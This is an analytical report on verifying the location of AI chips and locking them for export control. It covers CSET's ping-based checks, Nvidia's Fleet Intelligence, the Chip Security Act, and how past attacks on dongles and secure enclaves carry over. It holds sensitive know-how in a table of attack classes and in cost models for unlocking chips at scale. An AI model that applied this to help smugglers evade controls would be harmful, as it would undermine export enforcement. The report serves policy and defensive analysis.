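Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. An error of 20 miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond in the round-trip time of light through fibre. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same town.

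Many existing chips could probably support location checks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that a firmware update would be enough. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) notes that developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s.

### What a reply proves

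A valid reply proves only that something holding the chip's private key was within range of the server. An emulator in Singapore with a stolen key, like those researchers extracted from server processors, could answer on time while the chip ran in China.

Tee and Happel propose avoiding this weakness by identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*). They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A regulator would need similar accuracy across hundreds of thousands of chips, whose owners might be trying to disguise them.

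Even an accurate reply does not show who is using a chip. The location check would give the same result if a Chinese company rented computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. The US Department of Commerce addressed that problem separately in November 2026 with rules on remote access, which require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

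A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected. Unlike a chip that needs a licence, one that only has a location check will keep working if it never replies, so a missing reply is only a clue for investigators. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 chips abroad, smugglers have taken 1,000 of them offline, and 2% of the others are in storage or under repair. Then 2,980 chips would not reply, and about two thirds of them would be where they should be. Investigators would do better to look for whole shipments that stopped replying at the same time than to chase individual chips.

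Physical inspection can settle such cases. An inspector can count the chips in a building and compare their serial numbers with the sales records, which would reveal missing chips even if a computer with a stolen key were answering pings for them. An inspector may also learn who runs the site. But inspections are slow and expensive, and owners who know when to expect them can prepare. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, sensibly argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that visits should be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites.

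### What CSET recommends

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite signals and pings. It assessed whether a regulator could verify the result and whether the method was accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

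They then compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but because it held in every scenario, it is less likely to be due to a single poor guess. The team recommends pings as the main method, with inspections to follow up leads.

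CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had been more optimistic, estimating less than $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. Part of the difference may be that CSET's plan includes inspectors, who would have to visit sites around the world.

The benefits are also limited. Feldgoise expects location checks to generate leads and force smugglers to spend money getting round them, but he considers it impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. The report argues that the method's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. Feldgoise does not expect any enforcement system to stop smuggling completely, and thinks the realistic aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings.

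If each new owner had to report a chip's location, a dishonest owner could simply not report it. CSET therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET prefers that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company that ran them would be looking for evidence against its own customers.

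CSET advises BIS to let companies choose their own method at first, as long as it meets the four criteria, and to decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install it. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* explains that the software combines attestation data from the chip with the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, which makes it a form of ping-based check.

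The software, called Fleet Intelligence, is free and open source. Nvidia markets it mainly as a tool for managing data centres. It shows customers all their GPUs around the world, monitors the GPUs' health, and verifies cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers would use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved several times as many chips into China in two years.

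Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, no list of the chips covered, and no explanation of what would happen to a provider that refused. Nvidia has also said that attestation for the tool works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so it cannot get the same proof from the older H100s and H200s.

The requirement gives honest companies a way to show that they have kept their chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that he would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. But a buyer who already has smuggled chips has no reason to install it. Nvidia also still visits customers' sites after delivery. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

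### From a Senate bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

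That month, The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* contrasted the bill with Huang's recent remark that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China. Huang has since changed his position, saying in Senate testimony in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. Its central requirement, which Rehman quotes, gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to act. After that, any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country must have a mechanism for reliably checking whether someone has illegally diverted it. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and allows only techniques feasible on the date of enactment. It does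 not clearly cover a smuggled chip that stays where it is.

The committee defines a security mechanism broadly, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Ping-based checks are one option, and the Department of Commerce decides which measures to require, so the law could take effect without any change to a chip. Rehman objects to this flexibility and to the deadlines, which were shorter in the May 2025 version. But the flexibility is close to the trial period that CSET recommends, provided the department later excludes methods that do not work.

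The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The first two descriptions were reasonable because nobody had yet run a national system, but "infeasible" was harder to defend because Nvidia had demonstrated similar software the year before.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November that Nvidia had privately disagreed with the association. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports his recollection that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account gives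 one side of a private conversation, and he supports the bill. But he is also a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and the announcement about neoclouds less than three weeks later makes his account more plausible.

By then negotiators were considering adding the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott first signalled support for the package of chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December.

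Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, lists the Chip Security Act among three chip export measures in the US defense bill. On 9 December the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. If they became law in December 2026 with the committee's deadline unchanged, the Secretary of Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

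### Back doors, kill switches and China

Nvidia argued publicly against controls on chips in August 2025, under the slogan "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." It said that any hidden means of access or remote shutdown would be a vulnerability that hackers and hostile states could find, and that no government could reserve it for good purposes. It also predicted that such features would damage trust in American technology. Its main historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted from 1993. The government would have held copies of the keys so that it could intercept calls, and researchers found flaws in the design.

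China was already raising the same concern in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained back doors. Parameter, an investment news site, reported that Beijing later warned Nvidia against adding vulnerabilities and blocked Chinese technology companies from buying its hardware after security reviews. The Act was not in force, so it cannot have changed the chips, and China might have remained suspicious even if Congress had dropped the bill. China also wants its companies to use Chinese chips, which gave it another reason to discourage purchases.

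*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety campaign group CAIS Action Fund, replies that opponents have misread it. The bill states that it may not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The group adds that location data would stay with companies, and it rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip. That chip was meant to let the government read people's communications, whereas a ping reveals a chip's identity and approximate distance but not the data it is processing.

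This is a good answer to the claim that the Act requires a kill switch, but a weaker one to the concern about accidental flaws. A location check needs code that handles a secret key and communicates with a server outside the building, and a mistake in that code could let an intruder in, as mistakes in dongle software did. The risk depends on the design. Open code, like that of Fleet Intelligence, lets customers look for such mistakes, and a site inspection adds no code to the chip.

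Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that the bill does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. CSET's proposal for a single body that follows each chip from owner to owner partly answers this, but the records would soon be wrong unless every reseller reported sales accurately.

Opponents also have reason to suspect that location checks would lead to stronger controls. IAPS anticipated that regulators might one day use them to decide which chips to lock or slow down remotely. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in May 2025 that Foster wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. The Chip Security Act's promise about kill switches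 would not prevent a later law from requiring them.

Nvidia's position has also shifted. In 2025 it accepted remote monitoring and similar functions only as optional software under the user's control. It will now require neocloud providers outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, which checks their locations, as a condition of doing business with it. The software still cannot shut down a chip.

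## Which attacks carry over and which assumptions change

Three months after CNAS proposed operating licences for AI chips, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) objected that the idea was old. He wrote that a chip that will not run without a signed licence is conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), the family of copy protection that includes dongles.

Rohlf left open the possibility that such controls could work if defeating the lock was extremely expensive and the expense grew with every chip the attacker wanted to unlock. A separate key in each chip would meet the second condition if each extraction took custom equipment, but a design with a flaw shared by every chip would not. He thought the design had to be "near perfect" to be worth much in the long run, because an adversary who wanted the computing power would find any weakness in it.

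### The iPhone as a counterexample

The full CNAS report reviews how similar technology has fared. Rohlf thought its examples were good. He singled out the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which seemed to count against his own argument, and agreed that it had largely held up in recent years.

The Secure Enclave is a security processor inside the main chip of Apple's devices, including every iPhone since the 5s. It has its own read-only start-up code, encryption engine and protected memory. It verifies passwords and fingerprints, and Apple designed it to stay secure even if an attacker has taken over the rest of the phone. In August 2017 a hacker published what he said was the key that decrypts the Enclave's firmware, and the first reaction was alarm, according to MacRumors (2017). But a firmware key only lets people read the code, and the code does not reveal the unique identifier that each device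 uses for authentication. The leak would have done much more damage to a lock that relied on secret firmware.

This is fair evidence that a mass-produced security processor can resist people who have the device in their hands, but weaker evidence about AI chips. A thief with a stolen phone is working against the owner, who wants the Enclave to hold, whereas the owner of a locked AI chip would be the attacker. The Enclave also guards small secrets that never have to leave it. A lock on an AI chip would have to control a much larger processor, and an owner who could disconnect the two would not need to get inside the lock. Rohlf replied that getting round an export control matters far more than jailbreaking an iPhone (removing Apple's limits on what it can run), so adversaries would spend far more on it.

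Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, has raised other doubts that would apply even to a lock nobody ever broke, as Ansari reports. Heim and colleagues judged that a secure enclave could not yet prove the details of a customer's work to a regulator without somebody looking at the customer's code or data, though the technology was getting closer. With Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, he also warned that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and that central control of computing power could entrench existing inequalities. Publishers who used dongles hardly had to consider these problems, because a dongle checked only whether the customer had paid.

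### Old attacks on a new kind of lock

The table shows how the classes of attack from the earlier cases apply to the controls proposed for AI chips. It lists replaying recorded answers separately from emulating a whole device, because their chances of success differ. It also includes disguising work, which matters only for controls like Nvidia's mining limiter.

| Attack | Where it worked | Does it carry over? | Reason |
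|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the check | Simple dongles; MGE's servicing software | In part | Owners cannot edit signed firmware or silicon, but may be able to keep an older signed version that lacks the check |
| Replaying recorded answers | The AutoCAD lock | No | Every licence answers a new nonce or has a new serial number, provided the random numbers and counters work |
| Emulating the device | Several dongle families | In part | Nobody can cheaply emulate an AI chip's computing power, but an emulator with a stolen key can send false reports |
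| Extracting a key | Intel server processors | In part | It defeats attestation and location checks, but a chip that checks licences with a public key has no signing secret to lose |
| Exploiting a flaw | The IBM 4758; the Nintendo Switch | Yes | Chip controls also need code and circuits that somebody can get wrong |
| Injecting a fault | The Xbox One; Tesla's paid features | Yes | The owner has the chip in hand, though the work starts again with each one |
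| Altering the circuit | None of the main cases | In part | A state laboratory could do it, but slowly and one chip at a time |
| Using insiders or the supply chain | Nvidia's faulty driver, by accident | Yes | One leaked signing key would unlock every chip that trusted it |
| Disguising the work | Possibly Nvidia's mining limiter | In part | It helps only against controls that have to recognise what the chip is doing |

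Only the attack that made the Auto Key lock possible does not carry over. The attacks that carry over in full come from consoles, cars, banking hardware and Nvidia's own products. Most of them began with a mistake, which fits Harrison and colleagues' argument that design errors lay behind the best-known attacks on circuit boards.

### Copying a program and copying a computer

The Auto Key lock had to supply 127 bits of answers. But anything that stood in for a locked AI chip would have to do the chip's arithmetic, and hardware that could do it at the same speed would be another AI chip. A published method of unlocking AI chips is therefore useless to people who own none. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly argues that states can put verifiable controls on computing power more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main ingredients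 of AI, because computing power is a physical asset.

This advantage lasts only until the model is trained, because a trained model is a file that people can copy like any other software. Ansari notes that the weights, the numbers that make up a model, can spread without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material. The largest models can reach terabytes, but their size only makes theft a little easier to notice. If a control is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing, one group with enough unlocked chips could defeat it by training the model and publishing it.

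The number of chips an evader needs may also fall. Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to get a capable model with less computing power. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it, so if the original training used 10,000 chips for three months, 100 chips could adapt the model in the same time. A developer could also train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its output to train a smaller one that stays under a legal threshold. A lock that lets a few hundred chips through may be good enough against a project that needs 10,000, but not against one that needs 100.

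### A check the owner cannot edit

Ordinary dongles failed largely because the program that checked for them ran on the attacker's computer. On-chip controls move the check into silicon or signed firmware. In Rohlf's comparison, hardware is harder to defeat, but it makes every chip more expensive, takes up space that could hold more computing cores, and is difficult to update. Firmware is cheaper and more flexible, but he expected a state to obtain the code and search it for flaws, however well the maker had obfuscated it.

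He singled out memory-safety flaws, which let data overwrite parts of memory it should not reach. They are common in secure enclaves because programmers usually write the software in C, which does not prevent them. He also assumed that spies would target the source code and the engineers' devices. An attacker who would once have edited the program would therefore have to find a flaw in the firmware, steal a signing key, or wait for the maker to sign the wrong version, as Nvidia did in 2021.

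Ansari compares three places to put a control that counts a chip's work. Petrie's scattered security blocks provide redundancy but are exposed across the whole surface of the chip, with no single protected boundary. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect, but it gives an attacker a single target, and nobody has worked out how much passing all the chip's data through a second processor would slow it down. The cheapest choice is to reuse the counters that Nvidia already builds into the H100, which track arithmetic, memory use and power. Ansari considers them the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia made them for finding faults and firmware can access them. Ansari suggests using them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and keeping the sealed designs for agreements between states.

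### What it costs to unlock a chip

Rohlf's two conditions are easier to judge with a simple model. Let F be the fixed cost of finding a way to defeat a design, N the number of chips the attacker wants to unlock, and m the extra cost of each chip. Then

total cost = F + N × m

and the cost per chip is F/N + m. A pure class break has an m close to zero. A per-device attack has a large one.

The figures below are invented for illustration. They show the cost per chip for three values of m, with F set at $20 million.

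| Chips unlocked | m = $0 | m = $3,000 | m = $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | $203,000 | $230,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $23,000 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $32,000 |
| 100,000 | $200 | $3,200 | $30,200 |

A data-centre GPU can cost around $30,000. If the fixed cost F were $20 million and the cost per chip m were $3,000, an attacker who wanted 100 chips would pay nearly seven times the price of a GPU to unlock each one, and would give up or look elsewhere. An attacker who wanted 10,000 would pay $5,000 each, a sixth of the price. This attack meets Rohlf's condition that the cost should grow with every chip, yet it would hardly deter a large buyer. His other condition, that the attack should be extremely costly, has to apply to m, because F adds little to the cost of each chip when it is spread over many. With m at zero, F would have to reach $300 million before unlocking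 10,000 chips cost as much as buying them, and $3 billion for 100,000.

Much of m may come from chips that the attacker ruins. If each attempt costs w in labour, succeeds with probability s and otherwise destroys a chip worth P, then

m = (w + (1 − s) × P) / s

With w at $3,000 and P at $30,000, an attacker who always succeeds pays $3,000 per unlocked chip, one who succeeds nine times in ten pays about $6,700, and one who succeeds half the time pays $36,000. A lock that destroys the chip when it detects tampering therefore raises m more than one that is only slow to break, at least until the attacker has had enough practice. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* takes the same approach with its thousands of separate blocks.

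Attackers would also compare the cost of breaking the lock with the cost of getting the same computing power another way. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, studied the B30A, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from the B300, one of Nvidia's leading chips, and thought state subsidies could easily cover the difference. On a $30,000 chip, 20% is $6,000. A buyer who could legally get B30As without a lock would have no reason to spend much more than $6,000 a chip on breaking the lock on a B300, so strengthening the lock beyond that point would achieve nothing. The hypothetical attack at $5,000 a chip would cost less than this, so by IFP's reasoning a state could easily pay for it too.

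### Licences expire and chips age

A cracked copy of a dongle-protected program worked for as long as there were computers to run it. A licence for an AI chip, by contrast, expires, and the CNAS module would also force owners to install fixes. Rohlf doubted that fixing the chip would be so simple, because it would be in the adversary's hands.

Both may be right about different owners. An owner who uses a flaw before the maker repairs it might be able to disable the requirement for licences and updates. An owner who later gets a repaired chip cannot use the same method. Expiry should therefore work best against smugglers and resellers who rely on flaws that others discover, as most users of dongle emulators did. It would do little to stop a laboratory that discovers the flaw itself.

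Chips age, which limits what a successful attacker gains. Attackers got past both Nvidia protections (the mining limiter and the H100's secure mode) and five of the seven consoles with known dates in under three years. The exceptions were the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One. Three years is roughly the assumed working life of an AI chip, but even an attack that succeeds within that time may come late. If it takes two years to develop, the attacker gets one year of use for the money, and if the maker has fixed the weakness in the next generation, the attacker has to pay F again. If F is $20 million and the attacker has 10,000 chips, that adds $2,000 a chip. A state short of chips may well accept this, and may keep using old ones long after an American company would have replaced them.

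### Inspecting the building

Autodesk could not visit every drawing office to count its hardware locks, but large numbers of AI chips need a building, a power supply and cooling, which inspectors can look for. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely heavily on these physical signs, and most include on-site inspectors.

Inspectors can only visit buildings they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Petrie set out to defeat a secret project of about that scale, one aiming to obtain at least 10,000 unlocked chips. Such a project would be at the limit of what satellites can reliably find if it were in one building, and they would probably miss it if it were spread over ten.

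Spreading the work used to be impractical because the chips in a training run have to exchange so much data, but it is becoming more practical. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, and one training run whose computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is still unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models. Heim and colleagues foresaw a simpler version, in which a customer divides one training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough to report, much as money launderers split up deposits.

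Sales records help trace chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing a chip's owner does not show which building it is in. Epoch had identified the sites of only 15% of all the chips, although it was looking only for large data centres.

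Harack and colleagues deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions: that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms would improve quickly. They still concluded that a few years of serious effort could make rules about data-centre computing verifiable, though they rated such rules as unverifiable today. In one version of their plan, which does not depend on trusting the AI chip, engineers would install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and the states involved would jointly check one data centre where they could run confidential tests.

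### States, reluctant makers and chips without locks

Dongle publishers faced hobbyists, small firms and emulator sellers. The hypothetical $20 million is a trivial sum for a state, which can also buy many chips to practise on. Rohlf thought physical attacks were usually feasible for a state that could obtain large quantities of the devices. A state can also recruit insiders and, unlike an emulator seller, has no reason to advertise what it has found.

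Publishers wanted their locks to work because they lost sales when the locks failed. A chipmaker has already been paid for a chip that smugglers later divert. Adding a lock may also lose it customers, which may be part of why Nvidia opposes kill switches. CSIS argues that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room suppliers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel have to compete, even if their products are no better. A company that adds a lock only because the law requires it has little reason to make it stronger than required.

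CNAS expected this problem and proposed that the US Department of Commerce promise chip companies easier exports in future if they built in a specified set of security features. It also proposed a public prize for finding security flaws in existing AI chips. The results would be better evidence than those from the contests run by Wibu-Systems, since the government would set the terms instead of the vendor.

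Trade associations have asked for proof that location checks work worldwide before any law requires them. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without first deploying it. Its complaint is reasonable for location checks, which leave the chip running if they fail. A licence that shuts chips down by mistake could do much more harm, so the case for testing it in stages is stronger.

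Rohlf went too far in objecting that a control gives no protection at all unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it, since an adversary would otherwise take the easiest route to the computing power it needs. Chips without locks are scarce for a buyer under export controls, and they wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a lock on new chips would still reduce the total computing power such a buyer could get. The reduction would be slow, though, because the chips already smuggled into China have no licence check and will keep working.

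Chinese manufacturers may also fill part of the gap. In 2024 Rohlf noted that China had signalled it would start more than 18 semiconductor projects that year. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is "generations behind" in key equipment, and another that Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. Locks on American chips become less useful as Chinese chips catch up.

### What the public record leaves out

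The public record over-represents broken locks of every kind, including dongles. Suppose vendors had sold 100 designs and attackers had broken 30 of them. If the public heard about 90% of the broken designs but only 10% of the others, it would know of 27 failures and 7 successes, and would conclude that attackers defeat about 79% of designs instead of the true 30%.

Some of the missing cases are likely to be military. A second CNAS report (December 2024) notes that defence products already widely use hardware controls similar to those proposed for AI chips, and their makers have good reason to keep quiet about how these have performed. Ansari also allows that secret work by chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be ahead of the published research.

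There is also a bias in the other direction. An agency that breaks a lock may keep the break secret for years to go on using the method, so some locks that seem to have held have probably failed. Nobody knows how large either group is, so the public cases cannot provide a failure rate for locks in general, let alone for AI chips.

Broken dongles are better evidence of how locks fail than of how often they fail. The Auto Key lock shows that recorded responses can stand in for a genuine device, regardless of how many other dongles remained unbroken.

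Even a genuine failure may reflect what buyers wanted more than what engineers could build. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a forum post in defence of secure enclaves, blames much of their poor history on weak demand for high security. It argues that the technology to stop the 2025 attacks on server memory had long existed. Intel's early enclaves protected memory against replayed old data, but Intel dropped this protection because it slowed the processor.

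A law could require such protection in AI chips. But AI chip buyers care about speed at least as much as server buyers do, so the same pressure to skimp on protection would return whenever the rules allowed it.

### Tamper evidence as the standard

The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* argued that governments could impose safety rules effectively only if they could be sure that no credible effort would get round them. No hardware has met that standard against a state. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues, who support controls on chips, still listed protection against state attackers among the open challenges. In April 2026 Ansari proposed a lower standard, based on a survey of what engineers can build.

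Ansari's survey sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and grades each on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Most of the currently deployable mechanisms collect information or are administrative, such as cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections and export controls. Software location checks are nearly ready. Counting computation on the chip, off-switches and sealed enclosures all need more research, and mechanisms that let a training run start only after several governments have signed for it remain speculative.

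Ansari then matched the mechanisms to four settings: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a treaty with its own inspectors, and self-regulation by industry. Domestic regulators can do a good deal with existing mechanisms. A treaty mostly needs the least ready mechanisms, with physical inspection as the main exception. Ansari graded the mechanisms alone from the published literature, without an expert panel or independent tests, so the order of readiness is more reliable than any single grade.

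The lower standard follows from who the attackers are. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for weak firmware, flaws in the licence check or ways to rearrange their work. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also attack chips physically, but only selected ones. For both, it is enough that cheating costs more than complying. States can edit the circuits themselves, so the controls only have to ensure that their attacks leave evidence. Inspectors might find it on the chip, inside a sample they cut open, or in inconsistencies in a register of chips. Ansari models this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tries to ensure that somebody notices if nuclear material is diverted, rather than making diversion impossible.

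As an attacker unlocks more chips, the fixed cost F matters less, but tamper evidence makes discovery more likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that inspectors examine a random 1% of chips each year and recognise half of the altered ones they see. Each altered chip then has a 0.5% chance of exposing its owner that year. A state that altered 10 chips would face about a 5% chance of discovery, rising to 39% with 100 chips and more than 99% with 1,000. This assumes that inspectors can choose freely among all the chips and that nobody has found an attack that leaves no trace.

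It also assumes that the state admits inspectors and minds being caught, so it does not apply to buyers of smuggled chips. Even the IAEA works only with the consent of the states it inspects, and it cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Nuclear material is also easier to detect at a border than a smuggled chip, because it emits radiation and the chip emits nothing unusual.

Ansari also warns that governments have limited time to require locks on AI chips. They can do so because so few companies make the chips, and Ansari estimates that this leverage will erode by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared, the new chips would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034, by CNAS's estimates of development and adoption times. A tamper-evident enclosure might be widespread up to a year earlier if it were adopted at the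 same pace.
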